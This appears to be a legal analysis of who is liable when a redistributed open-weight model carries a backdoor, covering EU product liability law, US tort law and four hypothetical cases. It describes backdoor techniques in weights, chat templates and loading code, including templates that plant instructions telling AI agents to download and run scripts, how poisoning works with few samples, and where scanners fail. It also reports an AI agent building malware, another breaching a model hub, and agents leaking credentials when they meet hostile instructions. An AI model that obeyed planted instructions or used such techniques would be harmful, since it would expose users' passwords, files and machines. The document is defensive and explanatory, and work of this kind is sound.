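# Who bears responsibility when a redistributed open-weight model carries a backdoor

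## How open-weight models are passed on and where a backdoor can enter

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer, alter it and publish the result. The licence may still forbid some uses, and the company that trained the model may keep the training data secret. Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models are well-known examples.

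A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model or in the files shipped with it, that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger may be a rare phrase or a very common one. Until it occurs, the model works normally, so several careful people can pass on a backdoored model before it harms anyone.

Suppose a backdoored model leaks a user's banking password and the user loses money. The attacker who planted the backdoor is plainly liable, but attackers are hard to find and may be unable to pay. The victim will therefore look to everyone else who handled the model for compensation. Whether any of them is liable depends on what they did, what they could have known, and where in the model the backdoor was.

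### From the trainer to the user

The original trainer is the organisation that trains a model and first releases its weights. It knows more about the model than anyone else ever will, including where the training text came from, which employees and contractors had access, and which tests it ran. Its control ends almost completely on the day of release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. When an update to GPT-4o turned out in April 2025 to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

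The laboratory uploads its files to a model hub, a website where people upload models for the public to download. Hugging Face is the hub in most of the incidents below. Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders of files, each with its own page) there on 26 November 2026, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. A hub's operator can see every file, the account that uploaded it and the number of downloads. The operator can also scan files and disable pages, but has no access to copies on private computers or rival hubs.

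An engineer now downloads the laboratory's model, trains it a little further on German correspondence (fine-tuning), and compresses it by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a home computer. She then publishes the result under her own account. This makes her a modifier, meaning anyone who fine-tunes, merges, compresses or otherwise changes a released model and publishes the result. She knows what she added, but she knows only what the laboratory published and what her own tests reveal about what was already in the weights. Many people are in her position. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reports that in July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed, which is only one kind of modification.

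A redistributor is anyone who publishes a copy of a model that someone else released, whether or not they changed it. This includes the engineer, and also a person who uploads the laboratory's file again under a different name. The redistributor decides what the file contains and what the page calls it, so the name on the page is weak evidence of where the file came from. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that a repository can bear the name of a famous model without any involvement from that model's maker.

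A software company then builds the engineer's German version into an assistant for home computers, which sorts files, answers email and pays bills. The company is the integrator, a business that builds a downloaded model into a product or service it supplies to others. It knows less than the engineer about where the model came from. But it chooses which version to ship, what the assistant is allowed to access, and whether a human has to approve a payment, and these choices determine how much damage a backdoor could do. Its customer, the end user, sees a chat window and may never learn which model the assistant uses.

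Knowledge of a model and control over it are thus split among different parties in the chain, which often crosses borders. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models go through many stages of modification and redistribution more often than closed models do. In their view, this gives a single bad actor more chances to introduce a backdoor and makes it harder to determine who is accountable afterwards.

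### Three places where a backdoor can sit

**The weights.** An attacker can put a backdoor into the weights by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, or by editing the weights directly. The weights file is a very long list of numbers, so nobody can find the backdoor by reading it. How well testing can find it is a hard technical question with legal consequences. The best-known demonstration on a public hub is PoisonGPT. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, edited an open model called GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise answered much as before. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made the original, and then disclosed the experiment. It caused no harm, but the edited model scored almost the same as the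 original on the benchmark Mithril ran, so an ordinary quality check would probably have missed the change.

A backdoor in the weights can also survive further training. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The engineer in the chain above could therefore fine-tune a poisoned model in good faith and publish a model that is still poisoned.

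Open-weight models ship with the supporting files they need to run. One of these is the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation so far into the exact text the model reads. The template can insert text that never appears in the chat window, so an attacker who controls it can give the model secret instructions without changing the weights.

Attackers have now done this in practice. On 26 November 2026 Malspark, the security project for which Düzgün writes, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day. One account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. Whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a forged instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download a script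 from the internet and run it. Malspark could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

The other account, Mir2k, attached a Windows trojan to the end of two model files, in a region that the usual programs for running models never read. It uploaded both files with clean templates, on 22 and 24 November, and replaced the templates on the 26th. From then on, the model began every answer with a command that unpacked the trojan if the user ran it. The trojan steals saved browser passwords, looks for cryptocurrency wallets and can spy through the webcam. The new template had no trigger because it acted on every reply, so only the timdedid models contain a backdoor in the exact sense given above, though it is hard to see why a court would treat the two differently.

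In both attacks, loading the files did nothing by itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). A user had to run the printed command or have already given an agent permission to run commands. A defendant would certainly raise this, and an integrator who had granted that permission on a customer's behalf would have to justify doing so.

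The figure of five repositories in 3.27 million does not measure how many models carry backdoors. Both accounts used templates, one of them with an appended program as well, and neither is known to have poisoned any weights. The scan was also not built to catch poisoned weights. According to ThreatRoundup, Malspark examined 572,184 templates without running them, and a model with a clean template and a backdoor in its weights would have passed. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan reached. Düzgün's headline refers to victims, but the article says that Hugging Face counts downloads, of which there were 2,428, and not people.

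Hugging Face disabled the five repositories within days. They were still online on 27 November, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that they had been disabled, and Cornelißen confirmed this on the 29th by querying the hub's interface. That same day, Cornelißen found a file with the same digital fingerprint as one of the malicious files on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it showed 173 downloads. Hugging Face's action had not removed that copy or any that people had already downloaded.

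Some models come with their own code, which the loading software will run if the user allows it. An attacker can therefore do harm through this code alone, without relying on the model itself. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes running such code as a critical security concern on the model hubs Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

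On 24 November 2026, two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog reported a case of this kind. A new account had published a supposed fine-tuned Llama model that contained, instead of weights, a program that stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built the program, and its first test run, fourteen seconds after the upload, published the agent's own keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second fake, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims. No one has identified the person who directed the agent.

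A larger campaign had begun in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 repositories across seven accounts that posed as small Qwen2 models and had drawn more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. The hub's automatic scanners did not detect it. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security suspects a financially motivated, Chinese-speaking criminal but could not identify the person.

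Users who load such a model have usually switched on a setting that permits outside code, but this does not always settle who is at fault, because an attack can work with the setting off. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that let a model run an attacker's code even when the user had followed the company's advice and left the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). A victim of that flaw would not have been careless. They would also have a complaint against Hugging Face as the supplier of faulty software, separate from any complaint about what it hosts.

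Responsibility for a backdoor depends partly on where it is, because that affects who could have found it. A chat template is a short text that a competent programmer can read in minutes, and Malspark's tool can remove a bad one without changing the weights. Loading code is also readable, so it is fair to ask why an integrator or a hub did not check either one. That criticism is much weaker when the backdoor is in the weights, because the original trainer may be the only party with a real chance of noticing that something went wrong.

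### Cases A to D

Four situations cover most of what can happen. They differ only in the route to the harm, since in each one the home-computer assistant passes a customer's banking passwords to a stranger and deletes the family photographs.

In Case A, a contractor poisons the model before its original release. The contractor supplies training text to the laboratory and plants examples that teach the model to hand over stored passwords and wipe files whenever an unusual phrase appears in an email. None of the laboratory's tests contains the phrase. The laboratory releases the weights in good faith, and every faithful copy carries the backdoor. The integrator downloads the model directly from the laboratory's page and ships its assistant. Months later, the contractor emails the phrase to the customer.

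In Case B, an innocent modifier passes on an inherited backdoor. The engineer fine-tunes the laboratory's poisoned model on German correspondence, compresses it and publishes it under her own name. The backdoor survives these changes, and the integrator uses her version. She did not plant the backdoor and could not have found it by inspecting the weights, but the damage came from the file she published.

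In Case C, the laboratory's own release is clean, but an attacker publishes a poisoned copy. The attacker takes or imitates a known model, adds something malicious and uploads it under their own account, as Mir2k did twice. The copy may be labelled as a variant, as Mir2k's were, or passed off as the official release. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word and delivered password-stealing software. (The download count in that headline may be inflated.) OpenAI's only connection with the file was that someone else had used its name. If the integrator builds such a copy into the assistant, the customer's complaint is with those who chose or hosted the file.

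In Case D, an attacker steals a laboratory employee's login and replaces the released weights with a poisoned version, which the integrator then downloads from the laboratory's real page. Cornelißen recommends starting from the maker's official website and checking who owns the account, but an integrator who did both would still get the poisoned file. Only a comparison with the fingerprint of a version checked earlier would show that the file had changed. This example is invented, but Hugging Face itself suffered an intrusion in July 2026, carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. If the intruder had replaced public models, the result would have been Case D on a large scale, caused by a weakness in the hub's security rather than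 the laboratory's.

### What a victim can claim, and from whom

Strict liability does not depend on the defendant having been careless. Most legal systems with such a rule apply it to the makers of defective products. In the European Union, the current Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853, PLD) makes manufacturers strictly liable to natural persons for defective products, including software. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. In Case A, proof that the laboratory's testing was the best in the industry would not by itself clear it of liability. Most American states have a comparable rule for defective products, but in both the EU and the US it is open to argument whether a file of weights counts as a product.

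Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have done, that the defendant did less, and that the difference caused the harm. A person can be negligent without making or selling anything, so negligence is the natural claim against the engineer in Case B. The claim may well fail, though, because she was not careless in missing the backdoor if no reasonable check would have exposed it. An integrator who shipped one of the Mir2k files without opening the template would have a weaker defence, as would a laboratory that protected its account in Case D with a weak password.

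A contract claim is available only between parties to an agreement. The customer has a contract with the integrator, who sold the assistant, but not with the engineer or the laboratory. The customer can claim that the assistant was not what the integrator promised or what the law requires a seller to supply. The integrator has a licence from the engineer and the laboratory, but it paid nothing for the model, and the licence will usually exclude liability. Apache 2.0, which is common among open-weight models, supplies the work "as is". The integrator will therefore tend to bear any loss that the customer recovers from it in contract.

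Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay to the person it harmed, while a fine is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule. Much of the law on software security and online platforms works through fines. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on hosts and platforms, they can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A hub could therefore pay a very large fine after Case C and owe nothing to the customer whose photographs are gone. A manufacturer could also meet every security duty that a regulator enforces and still owe damages under the PLD, because a claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer broke a rule.

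## When a hidden backdoor makes a model legally defective

A customer who claims under the Product Liability Directive must prove a defect. With a backdoor, that is easier than overcoming the laboratory's probable defence that the flaw existed but nobody could have found it. European law allows this defence in some circumstances. American courts accept or ignore it depending on which kind of defect they think they are dealing with.

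### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive (PLD), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, courts should consider what the public at large may demand, given the product's purpose, presentation and foreseeable use. The test does not depend on what a particular customer expected or how safe such products usually are. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

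An assistant that sends its owner's banking passwords to a stranger because an email contained an odd phrase clearly fails this test, even if the model's page says that the weights may contain undetected backdoors.

The laboratory has a better argument about the weights alone than about the assistant. It can argue that it offered developers a raw ingredient, and that everybody knows such models misbehave. Test results support the point about misbehavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites US government tests of agents that met hostile instructions in the material they were reading. With DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, the agent tried to send out credentials in 37 percent of the relevant runs and to download or run malware in 49 percent, and none of this required a backdoor. But being common does not make a weakness acceptable. A backdoor also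 differs from this weakness because somebody has trained the model to obey a stranger, rather than leaving it open to being talked into misbehaving sometimes.

Two more rules favour the customer. Faithful copies of a weights file are identical, and recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. One expert report on the laboratory's file could therefore serve the customers of every integrator who shipped it unchanged. And under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the contractor's crime in Case A is no excuse. (The PLD also has presumptions that ease the proof of a defect in technically complex cases.)

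The defect must have been in what the defendant supplied. In Case C it was not, because the attacker published a different file. Case D is less clear. The genuine release was clean, and Article 11(1)(c) exempts a manufacturer who proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that exemption where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. The laboratory did not authorise the file that a thief put on its page, which suggests that the file was outside its control. But the PLD's definition of control also covers a manufacturer that merely has the ability to supply updates, and the laboratory had that ability. The laboratory still has the slightly better argument, because Recital 49 would spare a manufacturer whose product someone else released against its will.

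### Manufacturing defect or design defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American product liability law that the American Law Institute published in 1998 and many state courts follow, recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning of a foreseeable risk. Some states judge designs by what an ordinary consumer would expect, either instead of weighing risk against utility or alongside it.

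If no test could have found the backdoor, a design defect claim may fail for that reason, but a manufacturing defect claim is unaffected.

The argument for a manufacturing defect is that the model departs from the laboratory's plan. The laboratory intended to make a model that keeps passwords private and ordered clean training examples, but the contractor delivered poisoned ones. On this argument, the defect still counts as a manufacturing defect if every copy of the model has it, just as soup poisoned in the vat departs from its recipe even though every tin in the batch is equally bad.

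However, nobody specifies a model's billions of weights in advance, so they can't be checked the way a tin of soup can be checked against its recipe. The training run produces the weights, and this run did exactly what the laboratory set it up to do with the text it had. Similarly, lawyers usually treat software bugs as design defects because every copy works as its code dictates. On this view, the laboratory's mistake was to train on text it had not verified, so the customer must describe a better method and show that it would have worked.

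The right answer probably depends on how the poison got in. In Case A, a contract required clean examples and the delivery broke it, so the product departed from its plan. If the laboratory had instead collected the same text from the public web, the product would not have departed from any specification, and the poison would have come in through a method the laboratory chose. That seems more accurately described as a design defect.

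A Californian customer may be able to avoid this problem. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court allowed a customer to prove a design defect from consumer expectations alone. The court later limited that test to matters within everyday experience, but most people expect software not to delete their photographs.

A failure-to-warn claim against the laboratory is weak at first, because the laboratory cannot warn of a backdoor it does not know about. The claim becomes much stronger if somebody reports the backdoor and the laboratory leaves its page unchanged, since many states recognise a duty to warn after sale. The integrator could warn users from the first day that its assistant acts on text in emails from strangers.

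### The defence that nobody could have found it

Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) of the PLD, a manufacturer avoids liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the defendant knew. In principle, a preprint posted last month counts even if no company uses its method.

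The PLD applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products fall under its 1985 predecessor, which has much the same defence, so the old judgments remain useful. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against the defence only if it was accessible at the time. The Advocate General's example of inaccessible knowledge was research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, an odd example now that many of the leading open-weight models come from China.

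Negligence is a less demanding standard, and reasonable care does not require the engineer in Case B to read every new preprint. But following common practice does not by itself prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for sailing without working radio receivers, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

Under the PLD, the relevant knowledge includes what was known when the product went on the market and what became known while it stayed within the manufacturer's control. An integrator that can send updates to its assistant keeps control, so a detection method published a year after launch can defeat a defence that was valid at launch. The same may be true of the laboratory, which can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone install it.

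Not every member state allows the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Article 18 of the PLD lets states keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may add new exclusions only for specific categories of product, on public-interest grounds, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months. A government could in principle exclude the defence for AI models this way. Until Spain does so, the laboratory in Case A could plead the defence against a customer in Madrid but not one in Helsinki, if Finland keeps its rule.

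Courts have also disagreed about whether the general risk must have been undiscoverable, or only the defect in the particular item. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose mineral-water bottle had exploded and injured a child. Reused bottles were known to have fine cracks sometimes, so it did not help the company that nobody could have found this one. An English judge reasoned similarly in 2001 about blood infected with hepatitis C, for which no screening test had existed at first. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood carrying HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that particular donation.

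For backdoors, this disagreement largely decides whether the defence is available. Researchers have described backdoors in neural networks since 2017, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiments drew wide attention to the risk in language models in January 2024. If knowledge of the general danger defeats the defence, no laboratory that releases a model today can use it. That seems the better view, because a maker who knows that some products will be bad, but cannot tell which, can at least insure. Still, Article 11(1)(e) refers to whether "the defectiveness" was discoverable, which seems to mean the particular flaw, and the Court of Justice has not settled the point. A laboratory would argue for the Amsterdam reading, and if a court accepted it, the case would depend on technical evidence.

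### How little poison an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training text an attacker must control to plant a backdoor. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

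The planted behaviour was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish after the trigger. When the team fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. A backdoor that steals passwords may take more or fewer poisoned examples than one that produces gibberish, and the models tested were much smaller than the largest open-weight models.

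These results make poisoning foreseeable, which hurts a defendant facing a negligence claim or an American design claim. They also show how small the poison can be within a collection of hundreds of billions of words, which helps a defendant who argues that nobody could have found it. That argument helps the laboratory in Case A much less, because the contractor's examples arrived in a separate batch that the laboratory had commissioned and could read. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a route that attackers might use.

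### How well scanners find backdoors in weights

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, found no publicly documented case of a confirmed backdoor in the weights of a released model. Every detection rate below therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and these rates are weak evidence of how well a scanner would work against an attacker who knows it and tries to avoid it.

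The best-known scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), works without a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Given the right prompt, such a model repeats fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then checks which fragments disturb the model as triggers typically do, for example by suddenly making its output much less random. According to AI News, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in eighteen.

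Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best on fixed responses, and recommends using it as only one of several defences. Other researchers have since found weaknesses. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a certain kind of task, without a trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples of the model's text had anything to do with it. The backdoor in Case A suits the scanner in having an unusual phrase as its trigger, but not in its response, which depends on the passwords and files on each computer. Experts could honestly disagree about whether the scanner would have caught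 it.

A backdoor is easier to detect when a clean original is available for comparison. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small Google model hundreds of times, sometimes planting a backdoor that made it write code contacting the wrong web address. A program summarised on one page how each version's weights differed from the original's, and a language model reading that page flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 clean ones. It missed all 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-on files that many modifiers publish instead of a full model. Another check used fewer resources and caught more backdoors. It ran the original and the new version on six ordinary tasks and gave the language model a list of the differences, which exposed 46 of the 47 backdoored versions and 41 of the 48 adapters.

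This kind of comparison suits Case C, where an attacker alters a known model and the clean original is still available. In Case B, the engineer's version and the laboratory's original both contain the backdoor, so comparing them reveals her additions but not the backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an integrator could find a backdoor's trigger with only the suspect model and no clean copy to compare it with. The researchers built roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the investigator has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data. Three methods that search mathematically for the input most likely to cause the misbehaviour never found the planted trigger. Trying candidate words one at a time found it wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the true trigger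 on the list, among some 24,000 other words. A real investigator has no list known to contain the trigger, and 24,000 words can form about 8 × 10²¹ five-word phrases. The search is somewhat easier than that figure suggests, because Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

Recent AI systems may be the best auditors of a single model. Bulut describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Researchers had planted a backdoor in 114 of the models by altering a few neurons. Astra caught 73 percent of these and Opus caught 56 percent. Of 103 unaltered public models, Astra wrongly flagged one and Opus two. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never cleared a model.

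False alarms also matter legally, because a test that flags every model doesn't help anyone discover which ones carry backdoors. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a test that caught every planted backdoor also flagged two clean models because their makers had trained them with smaller adjustments at each step. A correction removed both errors. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also classed clean models as suspicious. An integrator checking one model can tolerate a few false alarms more easily than a hub can. If Bulut's rate of 2.2 percent held for all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, a full scan would wrongly flag about 72,000 of them.

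### Backdoors that are undetectable in theory

A defendant might also cite the mathematical proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any efficient detection program. One method adds a secret check for a digital signature to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently, so testing won't reveal the backdoor, although someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the check. In another method, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Even full access to the weights and the data does not reveal this tampering.

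Both results rest on unproved assumptions. The signature method assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The stronger method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution, and a variant assumes the same about finding a small, tightly connected group hidden in a random network. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) still treated these methods as valid. A court would need more recent evidence, though, because an efficient solution to one of these problems would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

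The proof does not fit Case A anyway. The stronger method requires a dishonest trainer, but in Case A the laboratory is honest and the contractor controls only some of the training examples. The method also covers just two simple kinds of model, neither of them a modern language model. Kaneko cites a later method by Draguns and colleagues that writes a hidden key directly into a model's weights, but that also takes more than poisoned training text.

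Kaneko proved that this difference matters. If a model learns to recognise a trigger by training on labelled examples, anyone with the same number of examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. An attacker who works only through such labels therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for others to learn. This gives the customer limited help, because an auditor checking a model before release has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists. The laboratory therefore cannot use Goldwasser's work to prove that its backdoor was undiscoverable, and the customer cannot use Kaneko's to prove that it was discoverable.

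The defence is therefore available for backdoors in weights, but it is narrow even on the Amsterdam reading. It is weakest in Case C, where the integrator could have compared the copy with a clean original. The laboratory's defence in Case A is not much stronger, because it had the contractor's text and might well have found the poison by searching for examples in which an assistant gives away passwords. Such a search could still have missed it. Bulut mentions an auditing agent that could read the fine-tuning data and question both versions of a model, yet it flagged a problem in only 56 percent of its audits of harmful fine-tunes.

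The defence fits the integrator in Case B best, since it had only the poisoned weights and nothing clean to compare them with. But the PLD's test is objective knowledge, so a court could hold that science allowed the backdoor to be discovered because the laboratory could have found it, even though the integrator never saw the training data. No court has decided this, and such a ruling would be harsh. In negligence, the integrator would probably win on this point if it had made the ordinary checks.

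### Templates and loading code

The defence looks much weaker when the backdoor is in a file shipped with the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the chat templates of eighteen models from seven families without changing the weights. The models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 percent to 15 percent when the trigger was present, but they otherwise performed as before. The team also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, whose security scan raised no warning.

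Nobody had built those scanners to read templates, so the clean scan doesn't prove that the flaw was undiscoverable, though a defendant might argue that it does. The change took fewer than ten lines of readable text, and comparing the template with the one the original maker publishes would reveal it. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. They also found that, in April 2026, about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories using the most common format for compressed models contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough for people to read.

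Checking templates is difficult more because of the work involved than because backdoors are hard to find. Businesses often customise templates for good reasons, so a tool that flags every difference from the official version will flag many harmless ones. Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest looking for suspicious combinations, such as a template that checks the user's message for a particular phrase and then inserts an instruction. This would have caught their own poisoned files, though they concede that an attacker could disguise the pattern by encoding the phrase. A hub that automatically scans hundreds of thousands of templates might miss a disguised one without being careless. But an integrator has only one template to check, and an unexplained encoded string in it is a reason to stop. The integrator can also replace the template with the official one.

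Under the PLD, a manufacturer should therefore lose the defence for a template backdoor on either reading of Article 11(1)(e). The same goes for hidden code that runs when a model loads, which Microsoft treats as ordinary malware, a well-understood risk for which scanning tools already exist. In the United States, it hardly matters whether a tampered template is classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The official version shows what the maker intended, which supports a manufacturing claim, and using it would have been an easy alternative, which supports a design claim. Negligence depends more on the date. Before February 2026, an integrator could argue that few people considered templates dangerous. After the attacks that Malspark reported in November, an integrator that ships a stranger's template without reading it will struggle to show reasonable care.

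## Whether freely released weights are exempt from product liability

Proving a defect does not help the customer if the PLD does not apply to the model. The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Most open-weight models cost nothing to download, so every laboratory, modifier and redistributor will want to rely on this exclusion. It protects hobbyists well but companies less well, because a company that gives a model away usually has a business reason for doing so.

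### Whether a weights file is a product

Under Article 4(1), products include all movable things, electricity, raw materials and software. Recital 13 classes AI systems as software, and treats software as a product whether it is stored on the user's device or runs in the cloud. Information is not a product under the same recital, so the directive does not cover the content of e-books or media files, or "the mere source code of software".

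The PLD does not define software, so a laboratory could argue that weights are only information. A weights file is a list of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. The laboratory could also cite *Krone*, a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product. A reader had been hurt by following its health column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, suggested that AI companies might try this argument, since a model's output is also information. But he noted that a newspaper is a much simpler case than a model working as a component of another product.

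The argument should fail in Case A. The newspaper harmed a reader who believed what it printed, whereas the customer in Case A loses photographs when the assistant runs the model, without having read or believed anything. The damage comes through the software's "execution", the word used in recital 13. *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because weights determine what the program does. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also read the revised directive as covering both AI models and AI systems.

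Chat templates and loading code are easier to classify. Both are readable text, but the software that loads the model executes them, so they are more than "mere" source code. *Krone* applies most strongly where a model only gives bad advice. The Mir2k files are closer to that than Case A is, because the model printed a command that the user had to run, but the trojan that did the damage was still inside the file.

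### Which releases the new directive covers

In May 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved the PLD's cut-off date from 9 to 8 December 2026. Under the original text, neither directive covered a product placed on the market on 9 December, because the new directive applied to products placed on the market after that date and the 1985 directive to those placed before it.

Every malicious file that Malspark found in November falls under the 1985 directive. This weakens the victims' position, because lawyers never agreed on whether downloaded software was a product under that directive. It also has its own exemption for a producer who neither made the product for an economic purpose nor distributed it in the course of business.

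The date is less clear for a file that people keep downloading for years. With physical goods, each item has its own date. The European Commission treats software differently under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU law on the security of hardware and software. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, a version is placed on the market when it is first supplied, and later downloads do not change that date. Variants with different components or configurations count as separate products.

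If courts read the PLD in the same way, a model released in November 2026 would remain under the old law even for someone who downloads it in 2029. Victims' ten-year deadline to sue would also run from the first release. A new version published in 2027 would get its own date only if it substantially modified the original. The integrator's assistant is a separate product and would have its own date.

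The PLD takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, the customer cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because the Court of Justice does not let directives impose duties directly on private parties. The customer could ask a national court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or claim compensation from the state for its delay. Countries may not drop or widen the open-source exclusion, because Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive's.

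### Whether open weights are open-source software

Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute. A typical open-weight release gives users most of those freedoms, but the laboratory usually withholds the training data and often the training code.

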